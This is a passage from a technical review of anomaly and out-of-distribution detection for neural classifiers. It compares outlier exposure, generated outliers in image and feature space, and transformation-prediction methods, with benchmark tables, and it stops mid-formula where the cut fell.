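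The class probabilities help here because they don't depend on how CIFAR-10 differs from OpenImages. The discriminator may score a picture of a wolf like a typical CIFAR image, but the classifier is often less confident about it than about a typical dog, so m is lower. Multiplying by m reduced the share of accepted CIFAR-100 images from 77.5% to 58.8%, about the same as with the plain classifier.

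### Why shared features helped

Training the discriminator and the classifier in one network improved the discriminator. Its average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 19.6%, compared with 23.5% when it was trained separately, and the share of celebrity faces it accepted fell from 8.7% to 0.9%. A likely reason is that a separate discriminator can stop learning once it finds any difference between the two collections, even a superficial one. In a shared network, the same layers are also trained to distinguish birds from trucks, which gives the discriminator features that describe objects.

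The classifier also seemed to benefit from shared training, even though its own loss included no outliers. Using its softmax probability alone, it averaged 29.3%, against 53.0% for the plain classifier. This gain is less reliable, because the result on uniform noise varied greatly across the five repeated runs, and there was practically no gain in the main experiment on CIFAR-100 (67.2% against 67.6%). Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, at 95.3% compared with 95.2%.

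Bitterwolf and colleagues also combined the plain classifier with the discriminator from the shared network. Using the mixture score, this pair reached 16.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 16.1% for the complete shared network and 21.4% for two entirely separate networks. The improvement over separate networks therefore came from the discriminator. An engineer who can't replace a working classifier could train a shared network and use only its discriminator alongside the existing classifier.

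A shared discriminator can also learn from unlabelled normal images. In one test, only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had labels. The confidence loss could use only the labelled images and had an FPR95 of 86.4%. The shared discriminator used the unlabelled ones as well and had an FPR95 of 28.4%. The classifier in the shared network was also more accurate, at 86.7% instead of 72.5%.

### When class information rescues a bad set of outliers

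Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the effect of poorly chosen outliers by training the CIFAR-10 networks with only house numbers as the outliers. The shared discriminator learned to recognise house numbers perfectly but detected other anomalies poorly, with an AUROC of 58.5% and an FPR95 of 73.0%. On those same anomalies, the product score from the same network had an AUROC of 90.2% and an FPR95 of 46.3%.

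The improvement follows from the formula. If p is almost the same for every input except house numbers, then p·m ranks the other inputs almost exactly as m, the ordinary softmax score, does. In this experiment, the softmax probability of the shared classifier alone had an AUROC of 90.1%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the classifier. Class information makes badly chosen outliers less harmful, but it can't replace well-chosen ones. With OpenImages as the outliers, the product score reached an AUROC of 97.3%, although on a slightly different set of anomalies.

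Combining the two can also make a good discriminator worse. On CIFAR-100, the separate discriminator had an average FPR95 of 32.5%, which rose to 41.9% when it was combined with the plain classifier through the mixture score. For house numbers, the rate rose from 14.3% to 69.4%. The classifier is right about only 77% of normal CIFAR-100 images and is presumably unsure about many of them, which lowers their scores. The threshold must then drop to keep accepting 95% of normal inputs, so more house numbers get through.

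The weight λ also affects this balance in practice. On CIFAR-100, training with the confidence loss gave an FPR95 of 52.4% with λ = 0.1, compared with 35.0% with λ = 1, mostly because the detector accepted more house numbers and noise. This would be expected if a small λ makes the detector rely mostly on the class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the choice of λ made little difference.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the product score, from either an extra class or a shared discriminator, when nobody knows what the anomalies will look like. Across five combinations of normal data and outliers, including one with larger ImageNet photographs of animals, it averaged 19.6% with the extra class and 18.4% with the shared discriminator, against 19.5% for the confidence loss. Its advantage is therefore mainly that it avoids the worst failures. It still works for the coins, and with bad outliers it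 falls back on the classifier. They leave open whether the mixture score is fundamentally better in some situations.

### Newer comparisons

Later studies have found larger differences between the designs, but those studies trained the designs less evenly. Bisgin and colleagues trained networks to recognise the dog breeds in ImageNet, with other four-legged animals as the outliers. When the test anomalies were devices, vehicles and food, the AUROC was 88.1% for a plain classifier, 88.8% for the extra class and 96.6% for the confidence loss. In a harder test, the outliers were dogs and the anomalies were other four-legged animals. The extra class scored 76.2%, slightly below the plain classifier's 77.3%, and the confidence loss scored 81.8%.

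Bisgin and colleagues scored the extra class by the largest probability among the real classes, which is the product score. They also weighted the training images so that each class, including "none of these", counted equally. With K breeds, the outliers have 1/K of the weight of all the normal data together, which amounts to λ = 1/K. For a hundred breeds, λ is 0.01, and even an input ten times as common among the outliers as among the normal data would get p = 0.91. The product score would then be close to plain softmax, and the extra class did perform roughly like plain softmax. The confidence loss avoided this problem because every image had the same weight. They left the tuning of these weights to future work.

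They also object to using AUROC for systems that have to classify as well as detect, because it ignores whether the accepted inputs get the right label. They prefer to set the threshold so that a fixed share of anomalies is accepted, then measure the share of normal inputs that the network both accepts and classifies correctly. When 1% of the devices, vehicles and food were accepted, the share of dogs accepted and correctly classified was 31.9% with the plain classifier, 36.5% with the extra class and 40.8% with the confidence loss. The methods rank in the same order as they do by AUROC, but the extra class looks more useful by this measure.

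Some newer methods merge the designs. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes one in which a learned function turns the energy into a probability that the input is normal, and the network trains on that probability with a two-class cross-entropy. This replaces the two margins with the discriminator's loss, while the energy still comes from the task classifier's raw outputs.

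The most recent comparison, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026), uses less familiar data. Shah trained networks to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The outliers were 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers misclassify them with high confidence. The table shows the AUROC for three kinds of anomaly and the class-averaged accuracy on leaves.

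| Design | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, softmax | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Confidence loss | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Energy-based training | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Extra output for outliers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.4% |

The plain classifier did worse than guessing on flowers and cars, so outliers mattered even more here than on CIFAR. Shah ranks energy-based training as the best method but leaves the extra output out of the ranking, treating it as an approximate upper bound for a detector that has labelled outliers. However, the confidence loss and energy-based training used the same 1,600 images, also labelled as outliers.

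The training did differ. The network with the extra output started from general ImageNet weights, while the other two started from the finished leaf classifier, and training with the confidence loss used a much lower learning rate. The extra output also had its own probability, trained with a two-class loss, rather than being part of a softmax. This makes it closer to a shared discriminator than to an extra class in the sense used above. With perfect training, it would rank inputs in the same order as energy-based training, so its lead of almost five points on flowers more likely comes from how Shah trained the networks than from what the two designs estimate.

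## Can outliers be generated from what a model has learned?

A generator of outliers can fail by producing samples too far from the normal data. A classifier separates such samples easily and learns little about where the normal data end. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two Gaussian classes in a plane. A small network trained to be unsure about 100 outliers scattered over a square 100 units wide stayed overconfident in the space around the two classes. When the 100 outliers came from a square 40 units wide, the network was confident only on the normal data and unsure everywhere else, including the outer parts of the larger square.

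If the generator copies the normal distribution exactly, the density ratio between the two classes is 1 everywhere. With equal class weights, the best discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every input, and its AUROC is 50%. This is the *near-copy problem*. One solution is to include the generator's density in the score. Another is to draw outliers only from regions where normal data are rare.

### Putting the density back into the score

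Hempstalk, Frank and Witten (2008), in *One-Class Classification by Combining Density and Class Probability Estimation*, wanted to recognise people by their typing, using training data from the legitimate user alone. They fitted a simple density μ to the normal data, drew as many artificial points from it as there were real ones, and trained a classifier to estimate the probability p(x) that a point is real. Bayes' theorem then gives an estimate of the density of the normal data:

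q(x) = ((1 − s)/s) · (p(x)/(1 − p(x))) · μ(x).

Here s is the share of real points in the training set, so the first factor is 1 when the two classes are equally large. The second factor corrects the fitted density wherever the classifier distinguishes real points from artificial ones.

Suppose the normal data follow the standard Gaussian, but the fitted Gaussian is slightly too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.9. A perfect classifier would give these values:

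| x | p(x) | p/(1 − p) | Fitted density μ(x) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.443 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 1.44 | 0.0375 | 0.0540 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 5.88 | 0.0000228 | 0.000134 |

The classifier alone ranks 4 as the most normal of the three points, because points there are even rarer under the fitted Gaussian than in the normal data. Multiplying by the fitted density restores the right order. *Classifier-Adjusted Density Estimation for Anomaly Detection and One-Class Classification* (Friedland, Gentzel and Jensen, 2014) points out that if the fit is perfect, p is 1/2 everywhere and the formula returns the fitted density. Generating points that closely match the normal data therefore does no harm as long as the score includes the density.

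Hempstalk and colleagues tested the formula on 15 standard datasets, treating each class in turn as normal. They used a Gaussian with independent features for μ and a collection of decision trees as the classifier. On measurements of proteins (ecoli), the trees alone had an AUROC of 51.6%, the Gaussian alone 93.0% and the product 92.8%. The Gaussian fitted so well that there was almost nothing left for the trees to learn. On measurements of printed letters, the three figures were 70.1%, 88.7% and 90.4%. The product beat the trees on every dataset, but it beat the Gaussian on only six, lost on four and tied on five, so most of its success came from the Gaussian.

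Friedland and colleagues tested three initial densities with five kinds of classifier on 76 tasks, and including the density raised the average AUROC for all 15 combinations. They also dispute the claim by Hempstalk and colleagues that uniform noise is useless as a second class in many dimensions, since uniform noise paired with a random forest was among their best choices. However, their datasets had at most 166 features, far fewer than a small photograph has. Multiplying by the density also fixes the gap at x = 7 in the earlier example with a uniform reference on [−5, 5]. The reference density is zero at x = 7, so the product is zero and the detector flags the point.

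The product ranks inputs by density, which amounts to using a uniform reference again. However good the classifier is, the product should therefore repeat the mistake of density models that assign higher density to house numbers than to photographs. Ren and colleagues largely avoided that mistake by dividing by the density of a background model instead of multiplying. Multiplying makes sense only if low density is a good sign of an anomaly.

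### Training a generator to aim for the edge

Lee and colleagues used a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which produces samples but doesn't compute their density, so the formula above isn't available. A GAN consists of a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. In ordinary training, the generator improves until its images resemble the normal data. Lee and colleagues added a term to its loss, so that it minimises

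β · (average of KL(uniform ‖ class probabilities)) + (average of log(1 − D)),

where both averages run over generated images, D is the probability that the discriminator assigns to an image being real, and β is a weight. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the task classifier gives every class the same probability and grows as it favours one class.

The first term is high for an image that resembles a typical cat photograph, because the classifier gives one class a high probability, and the second is high for static, because the discriminator classifies it as fake. The loss should be lowest for images that look fairly real but belong to no particular class, which Lee and colleagues expect to find at the low-density edge of the normal data. Training alternates between the GAN's generator and discriminator and the task classifier, and the confidence loss pushes the classifier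 to assign similar probabilities to every class for the generated images.

This lowered the FPR95 of the softmax score from 86.0% to 60.9% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and photographs of scenes (LSUN) as the anomalies. It fell from 53.7% to 1.1% with house numbers as the normal data. However, Lee and colleagues tuned the training settings on 1,000 images from each anomaly dataset, so they used some information about the anomalies before the test.

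The method assumes that a classifier trained to be uncertain at the edge of the normal data will also be uncertain everywhere beyond it. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) states this assumption explicitly. Even if it is true, the outliers need to surround the normal data. In a two-dimensional test in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019), the GAN produced points close to the normal data after much tuning, but they covered only part of the boundary. The loss doesn't reward the generator for covering all of it. Lee and colleagues had obtained a better result in their own toy test, but their classifier had already been trained on nearby outliers, so it could guide the generator to the right places. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) proposes a different generator,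 whose points form a closed curve around the toy data.

### Outliers made of features

Generating a convincing image is difficult, and a detector that uses learned features doesn't need one. In *VOS*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) generate only the vector that the layer before the output would compute for an outlier. They assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with its own centre c_k and a shared covariance matrix Σ. Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

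In such a distribution, the density of a vector v depends only on its *Mahalanobis distance* from the centre,

d(v) = √((v − c_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − c_k)).

Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance measured in standard deviations, with correlations taken into account. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A vector 3 units from the centre along the first feature has a Mahalanobis distance of 3, while a vector 10 units away along the second has a distance of 1. A low density means a large Mahalanobis distance, so the unlikely region lies outside an ellipsoid around the centre.

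For each class, VOS fits a Gaussian to the features of 1,000 examples, draws 10,000 vectors from it and keeps the least likely one as an outlier. It trains the network to distinguish these outliers from normal inputs by their energy, and repeats the fitting and sampling as training changes the features.

Sampling only the unlikely region avoids the near-copy problem. Suppose the fitted density is exactly right, and the outliers come from the region that contains the least likely 5% of normal data. Outside that region there are no outliers, so a perfect discriminator outputs 1. Inside it, the outliers are 20 times as dense as the normal data, so with equal class weights the discriminator outputs 1/21, or about 5%. It has therefore recovered a density level set, now in feature space. VOS samples much further into the tail than 5%, but in many dimensions its outliers are still close to the normal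 data. In a Gaussian with 512 dimensions, the least likely of 10,000 vectors is typically only about 12% farther from the centre than an average one.

Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on *object detectors*, networks that draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. The normal data were the 20 kinds of object in the PASCAL VOC photographs, and the anomalies were other objects from the COCO collection. VOS had an FPR95 of 47.5% and an AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 56.9% and 83.7% for the energy score without outliers. They also trained the same detector on other kinds of artificial outlier:

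| Outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Real features with added noise | 68.0% |
| Images from a GAN | 83.7% |
| Gaussian noise in feature space | 86.0% |
| VOS | 88.7% |

Adding noise to real features probably left them too close to the normal data. Plain Gaussian noise came within three points of VOS, so modelling each class helped only a little here.

### Without the Gaussian

Real features may not form ellipsoids, so *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS; Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) measures how crowded the features are around each normal example by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. NPOS picks the examples with the largest distances, which should lie at the edge of the normal data, and adds Gaussian noise to each to make several candidates. It keeps the candidate farthest from its own k-th nearest neighbour among the normal data.

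With 100 ImageNet classes as the normal data and photographs of plants and animals, scenery and textures as the anomalies, NPOS had an average FPR95 of 5.8%, compared with 19.2% for VOS. Both started from CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions. NPOS also trains its features to cluster tightly around a centre for each class, so the outliers may not explain the whole difference. In a later comparison on the same 100 classes, with a less accurate network, the averages were much worse, at 44.0% for NPOS and 49.0% for VOS, so the features seem to matter at least as much as the way of sampling from them.

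The near-copy problem can also return with NPOS. *OVOR* (2024), a study of networks that learn new classes over time, notes that NPOS can produce outliers that lie among the training data. A normal example can have distant neighbours only because its class is sparse there, and noise may move it towards the middle of the class instead of outwards. The loss then trains the network to reject features that normal inputs also have.

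*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* controls both the direction and the distance of its synthetic outliers. It sets aside the directions that account for, say, 90% of the variance in the features, then finds those in which the features vary least. Starting from the centre of the normal data, it moves along one of these directions, or along their average, until the Mahalanobis distance lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of held-out normal data. Along a direction with variance λ, a Mahalanobis distance of d requires a step of d√λ. The idea is that a small change in a feature that rarely varies is a better sign of an anomaly than a large change in one that varies often. The method did better than earlier ones on near anomalies.

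However, the percentiles don't guarantee that the outliers are hard to recognise. In a 512-dimensional Gaussian, the 95th percentile of the distance is about 24. A normal vector reaches that distance by deviating slightly in hundreds of directions, whereas these outliers are 24 standard deviations from the mean in a single direction. A network could learn to reject them by checking that direction alone.

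### From features back to pictures

Nobody can tell by looking at a feature vector whether it represents a plausible anomaly. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces Dream-OOD, a method that turns these vectors into pictures with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates an image by removing noise step by step, guided by a vector that represents a text prompt. Dream-OOD first trains an image network so that the features of each photograph match the vector for its class name. It then finds outlier features with the nearest-neighbour procedure from NPOS and gives them to Stable Diffusion in place of a class name's vector. An outlier near "hen" might become a picture of something that is not quite a hen. The task classifier then trains on these pictures.

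The table gives the results for 100 ImageNet classes, with the average over four sets of anomalies and the FPR95 for textures alone.

| Method | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | Textures, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no outliers | 48.7% | 89.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, no outliers | 41.4% | 91.2% | 12.9% |
| GAN | 85.4% | 67.0% | 91.0% |
| VOS | 49.0% | 90.0% | 66.1% |
| NPOS | 44.0% | 89.0% | 9.0% |
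| Dream-OOD | 38.8% | 92.0% | 54.0% |

Dream-OOD has the best averages, but its lead over a plain nearest-neighbour score that trains on no outliers is small. It accepts more than half of the textures, probably because the outliers it generates from slightly altered class names are pictures of objects, which don't look much like a close-up of a brick wall. VOS is no better than the energy score by FPR95, and training on the GAN's outliers is far worse than training on none.

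*BOOD* (2025) generates outliers between classes. It takes the features of normal images near a decision boundary, pushes them across it, and uses a diffusion model to turn the results into images. This assumes that anomalies resemble mixtures of known classes, but a feature vector that crosses from cat to dog may describe an odd-looking dog. *BOOD* acknowledges that the classifier can misjudge whether a feature has crossed the boundary, and that the method may work less well when the normal data look very different from the diffusion model's training images.

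Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, object that a small change to the prompt vector can have unpredictable effects, because the picture may still show an ordinary member of the class or may show something unrelated to it. They instead start from an ordinary class prompt and steer the picture as it is generated. Each step changes the picture in a direction that raises the task classifier's energy, or that moves the picture's features away from their nearest normal neighbours. Large changes give pictures that are easy to reject and small ones give near copies, so Gao and colleagues mix pictures from 25 combinations of two step sizes instead of looking for a single best setting.

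The paper reports better detection than earlier methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its detector also uses a new score that combines energy with nearest-neighbour distance, and it weights the two by comparing the whole test set with normal data. A system that receives one image at a time can't do this. Because the score is new, any comparison with older methods also has to separate its effect from that of the generated images.

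### Painting anomalies into street scenes

In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) chose their outliers by asking ChatGPT for a list of objects that would be unusual in a street, such as household items and animals, rather than by using learned features. Stable Diffusion then painted these objects into photographs taken from cars, either on the empty road or in place of a familiar object. It sometimes painted the wrong thing, such as another car instead of a penguin. A second model, which finds objects by name, checked each result, corrected the box around the object and removed the failures. The researchers then trained an object detector on the pictures, with one extra class for all unusual objects.

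They measured *average precision*, which rises when a detector finds more of the objects, draws more accurate boxes and raises fewer false alarms. Their best detector scored 57.6%, 29.4% and 39.2% on three sets of real street anomalies, while the strongest competitor scored 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7%. They also retrained VOS on the same street photographs without the painted objects. On one set of road scenes, it found 16 of the 557 obstacles, while a comparable detector trained on the painted scenes found 474.

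That difference comes more from where the outliers enter the network than from their quality. VOS scores only the bounding boxes the object detector has already drawn, and a detector trained on cars and pedestrians learns to treat a box of tiles on the road as background. Painted objects also train the part of the detector that draws the bounding boxes. The gain came with 471 false alarms, compared with 17 for VOS, and slightly worse detection of familiar objects. Ilyas and colleagues found that accurate bounding boxes and labels mattered more than the number of painted objects or what they showed.

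### Anomalies with ordinary features

VOS, NPOS and the methods that build on them assume that an anomaly has unusual features. Training a task classifier does not ensure this, because the classifier learns features that separate its own classes. Suppose the cat and dog network computes a single feature, with cats around −3, dogs around 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for each. An airplane with a pointed nose has a feature value of 3.2. Its Mahalanobis distance from the dog mean is 0.2, which makes it more typical than 84% of real dogs. VOS would place its outliers several standard deviations from each class mean, so training on them would not help the network detect the airplane as an anomaly.

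If anomalies and normal data have the same distribution of features, every detector that reads only those features has an AUROC of 50%, however well-chosen the outliers. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* acknowledges a milder problem, that synthetic outliers may overlap with normal data when the features don't separate normal from abnormal. Experiments with VOS suggest that such overlap occurs in practice. A detector that scored by Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 59.3% on the COCO objects, so many unfamiliar objects were probably no farther from the class centres than familiar ones. It reached 84.9% when the normal data were driving scenes. Later studies have measured the overlap of features directly.

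Outliers in feature space can't do much to correct this. They enter the network at its last layer, so their part of the loss doesn't directly train the earlier layers to compute anything new, such as whether the object has wings. Pictures can train those layers because they pass through the whole network. But Dream-OOD and GOOD still use a network's features or outputs to decide which pictures to make. If the network doesn't distinguish an airplane from a dog, nothing steers either method towards airplanes. The painted street scenes depend instead on a list of objects that comes from outside the network.

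### Generated outliers or real ones?

Few studies compare generated and real outliers directly, and the result depends on which real outliers are used. When Lee and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network with real house numbers as outliers, it detected 10.5% of the scenes at the usual threshold, compared with 14.0% when it trained without outliers. With outliers from the GAN, it detected 39.1%. A house-number network detected all of the scenes when it trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, and 98.9% with outliers from the GAN. Generated outliers can therefore work better than a narrow collection of real images, but they had no advantage over a varied one.

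Real outliers have generally worked better than generated ones when a large pool is available. In the VOS experiment on PASCAL VOC, Outlier Exposure with photographs from OpenImages reached an AUROC of 90.2%, compared with 88.7% for VOS, but this gap was only slightly larger than the variation between runs. The gap was much wider on CIFAR-10, where the average FPR95 was 24.9% with VOS and 3.3% with Liu and colleagues' earlier energy-based training on web photographs. Both studies report the same results for the untrained scores, so the networks and test sets appear to match. Some of the advantage may come from web photographs that resemble the test anomalies, which is also why a varied pool is useful in practice.

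Diffusion models blur the distinction between collecting outliers and generating them. Dream-OOD needs no separate collection of outliers, but it generates them with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on five billion captioned images, far more real data than Outlier Exposure used. For data that no large generator covers, such as the sounds used to detect machine faults, engineers still have to choose between a small pool of real outliers and samples from a model fitted to the normal data.

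## Can the comparison classes be made by transforming the normal data?

An engineer who has neither a pool of outliers nor a good generator can still make comparison classes by altering the normal data. Rotating a photograph or cutting a piece out of it takes very little computation. One method is to train a network to identify which alteration was applied, and to flag an input as anomalous if the network does this poorly on altered copies of the input. Another is to treat the altered copies of the normal data as the anomalies.

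### Naming the transformation

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, trained a network to identify which of 72 transformations had been applied to an image. Each transformation combines a mirror flip or no flip, a shift of a quarter of the image in either direction or no shift along each axis, and a rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees (2 × 9 × 4 combinations). They applied all 72 to every normal image and labelled each copy by its transformation. When trucks were the normal class, the 5,000 truck images in the CIFAR-10 training set became 360,000 labelled images, and an ordinary classifier learned to predict the labels without any anomalies in its training data.

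To score a new image, the detector applies each of the 72 transformations to it and records the probability that the network assigns to the correct transformation. The simplest score is the average of these probabilities. Here is an invented example with only the four rotations and a network trained on trucks.

| Image | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck (normal) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
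| Frog seen from above (anomaly) | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Car (anomaly) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Guessing would give an average of 0.25. The network can orient a truck by its wheels and the road beneath it. The frog has neither, so it scores low and a threshold of 0.8 flags it, but the same threshold accepts the car because it has both.

Golan and El-Yaniv mostly used a more elaborate score. For each transformation, they fitted a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one) to the network's outputs on the normal training images. They scored a new image by how likely its outputs were under these distributions, so a confusion that is common among normal images lowers the score only slightly. They describe the simple average as only slightly worse. Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General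 Data*, found a larger difference when they ran the method without the Dirichlet step. The AUROC fell from 86.0% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.5% to 79.8% on pictures of clothing.

Even so, 86.0% was a big advance in the one-vs-rest test on CIFAR-10, where Deep SVDD had reached 64.8%. Results varied a lot between classes, from 95.7% for cars to 72.4% for cats. On larger photographs of cats and dogs, the method averaged 88.8%, while all its competitors scored close to chance. With groups of CIFAR-100 classes as the normal data, it scored only 58.0% on invertebrates other than insects. A one-class SVM on raw pixels scored 65.0%, although it had the advantage of settings chosen on the test anomalies. Golan and El-Yaniv attribute the method's poor result to the variety within such groups.

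They also gave a CIFAR-10 task classifier a second set of outputs for identifying transformations. On resized Tiny ImageNet images, this detector scored 95.7%, compared with 92.1% for ODIN. Artefacts in the resized images made this test too easy, so Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) made a corrected set in *CSI*. A similar detector, trained without class labels to identify rotations and shifts, scored 94.2% on the faulty images and 86.7% on the corrected ones.

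### What the score compares

The theory of density ratios helps to explain both the successes and the failures. Let q be the density of the normal images and R₀ to R₃ the four rotations. Rotating an image only rearranges its pixels, so a perfectly trained network would give the correct rotation a probability of

q(x) / (q(R₀x) + q(R₁x) + q(R₂x) + q(R₃x)),

and this number would be the same for all four copies of x. Apart from a factor of four, it is the density ratio between the normal images and a reference distribution of normal images turned in all four directions.

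Rotated copies have the same colours, contrast and smoothness as the originals, so these properties cancel out of the ratio, much as the background does in the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues. This may be why predicting rotations avoids the best-known mistake of density models. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies, Tack and colleagues report an AUROC of 97.6% for predicting rotations and 8.3% for Glow's likelihood.

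But the ratio compares an image only with its own rotations. A car can be a thousand times rarer than a truck among the normal images and still score close to 1, if rotated cars are much rarer still. Even a perfect network would therefore measure whether an image is the right way up, not whether it is normal. In practice the method works because a real network learns cues for telling which way up a truck is, and its predictions tend to be less confident when those cues are missing, although nothing in its training requires this.

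The cues seem specific to the normal class. Golan and El-Yaniv trained a network on the handwritten digit 3, then gradually altered images of 0 to raise their score. The zeros came to resemble 3s, while images of 3 hardly changed under the same procedure.

If the normal objects look the same after the transformation, the score becomes useless. When q(x) is equal for all four rotations, the formula gives 1/4 for every normal image, and the network has no reason to learn anything about the objects. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Anomaly Detection for Images*, warn of this for symmetrical objects. Golan and El-Yaniv demonstrated it with pairs of digits and only two transformations at a time:

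| Normal digit | Anomaly | The network distinguishes the original from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | its mirror image | 64.6% |
| 3 | 8 | its mirror image | 95.7% |
| 8 | 3 | a copy shifted by 7 pixels | 91.9% |

The first network had little to learn because an 8 looks much the same as its mirror image. Flipping a 3 changes it visibly, and a network trained on 3s and their mirror images gave uncertain predictions for 8s. Shifting works for the 8 because the shifted copy is visibly off-centre.

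The method also fails if the anomalies are as easy to orient as the normal data, like the car in the invented example. Tack and colleagues trained a network to identify how photographs from 30 ImageNet classes had been rotated. It detected close-ups of textures with an AUROC of 89.9%, but scored only 52.6% on scenery, barely better than guessing. A likely reason is that most scenery, like many of the normal photographs, has sky at the top and ground at the bottom, whereas a close-up of gravel has no right way up.

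### Distances instead of probabilities

Bergman and Hoshen object that the network's probabilities are meaningful only for inputs like those it trained on. Transforming an anomaly never gives an image that belongs to one of the training classes, but the softmax must still assign those classes probabilities that sum to one, and these can take almost any values. Outlier Exposure would help by training the network to give all transformations the same probability on real anomalies, but they point out that tabular data varies too much between applications for there to be a general pool of outliers.

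Their method, GOAD, combines naming transformations with the enclosing ball of Deep SVDD. A network f computes features, and each transformation m has a centre c_m, the average of the features of all normal training data after that transformation. Training pulls each transformed example towards its own centre until it is closer to that centre than to any other by a fixed margin. The probability of the correct transformation is then

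(exp(−‖f(T_m(x)) − c_m‖²) + ε) / (Σⱼ exp(−‖f(T_m(x)) − c_j‖²) + Mε),

where M is the number of transformations and ε is a small constant. The anomaly score adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities.

The constant ε prevents the formula from giving confident probabilities to examples far from every centre. Suppose there are two transformations and one feature, with centres at −2 and 2. A normal example under the second transformation lands at 2, and the formula gives that transformation a probability of almost 1. An anomaly under the same transformation lands at 10, where its squared distances from the centres are 144 and 64. Without ε, the probability would again be almost 1, because exp(−64) is so much larger than exp(−144). With ε equal to one millionth, both exponentials are negligible by comparison, and the probability drops to 1/2. Adding ε introduces a uniform reference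 distribution again, this time in feature space. It is like spreading a thin layer of extra data evenly over that space and dividing it equally among the transformations.

GOAD reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 with the transformations of Golan and El-Yaniv, but other results cast doubt on whether its distances were responsible for the gain. When Tack and colleagues gave several methods the same kind of network, GOAD scored 85.1% and a classifier that only predicted rotations scored 88.4%. *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021) found that an ordinary classifier did about as well as GOAD's distances on tabular data, and Bergman and Hoshen themselves got a better result with softmax on one of their four tabular datasets.

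### Random transformations for tables

Nobody can rotate a row of blood measurements, so GOAD multiplies each row by a random matrix and, optionally, adds a constant:

T_m(x) = W_m x + b_m.

This class of *affine* transformations includes rotations, flips and shifts of images, because they all rearrange pixels. For tables, Bergman and Hoshen drew every entry of W_m from a Gaussian and set b_m to zero. They used 256 matrices for most datasets and trained the network to predict which one had produced a given transformed row.

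Suppose, for example, that the second number in every normal row is twice the first, as in (1, 2) or (3, 6), and that one transformation leaves the row unchanged while another swaps the two numbers. The network can identify the transformation by which number is larger. It then misclassifies both versions of the anomaly (2, 1), and these errors reveal the anomaly. But it can classify both versions of (100, 200) correctly, even if no normal row contains numbers above 10, because the second number is still twice the first. Whether GOAD flags such a row depends on where the network happens to map it in feature space.

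The comparison below uses two medical datasets (heart rhythms and thyroid function) and two versions of a dataset of network connections. The threshold is set to flag exactly as many rows as there are anomalies, so the F1 score in the table equals the share of anomalies caught. Setting such a threshold in practice would require knowing how many anomalies to expect.

| Method | Heart rhythms | Thyroid | Connections, attacks as normal | Connections, attacks as anomalies |
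|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 45.8% | 38.9% | 79.5% | 83.2% |
| Isolation forest | 57.4% | 46.9% | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| Deep SVDD | 53.9% | 70.8% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| GOAD | 52.0% | 74.5% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| NeuTraL AD | 60.3% | 76.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

In the first version of the connection data, four fifths of the records are attacks, so researchers treat the attacks as normal and the harmless connections as anomalies. GOAD's lead over Deep SVDD is small or absent, and on heart rhythms it does worse than an isolation forest, a much older method that flags points a few random splits of the data can isolate. Random matrices did not work well for photographs because they destroy the arrangement of neighbouring pixels that image networks rely on.

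### Learning the transformations

The last row of the table comes from *Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images* (Qiu, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2021). Its method, NeuTraL AD, learns the transformations together with the features. Each transformation is a small neural network that, for example, blanks out parts of a recording by multiplying it by a mask.

This can't be done by training the transformations and the classifier of Golan and El-Yaniv together. The easiest way for them to succeed would be for transformation 1 to turn every input into the same fixed pattern, transformation 2 to turn it into another, and so on. The classifier would then name every transformation perfectly, for anomalies as well as for normal data. Qiu and colleagues therefore require that the transformed copies still carry information about the original, and that they differ from one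 another. Their loss for an input x with transformed copies x₁ to x_K is

−Σₖ log [ s(xₖ, x) / (s(xₖ, x) + Σ_{l≠k} s(xₖ, x_l)) ],

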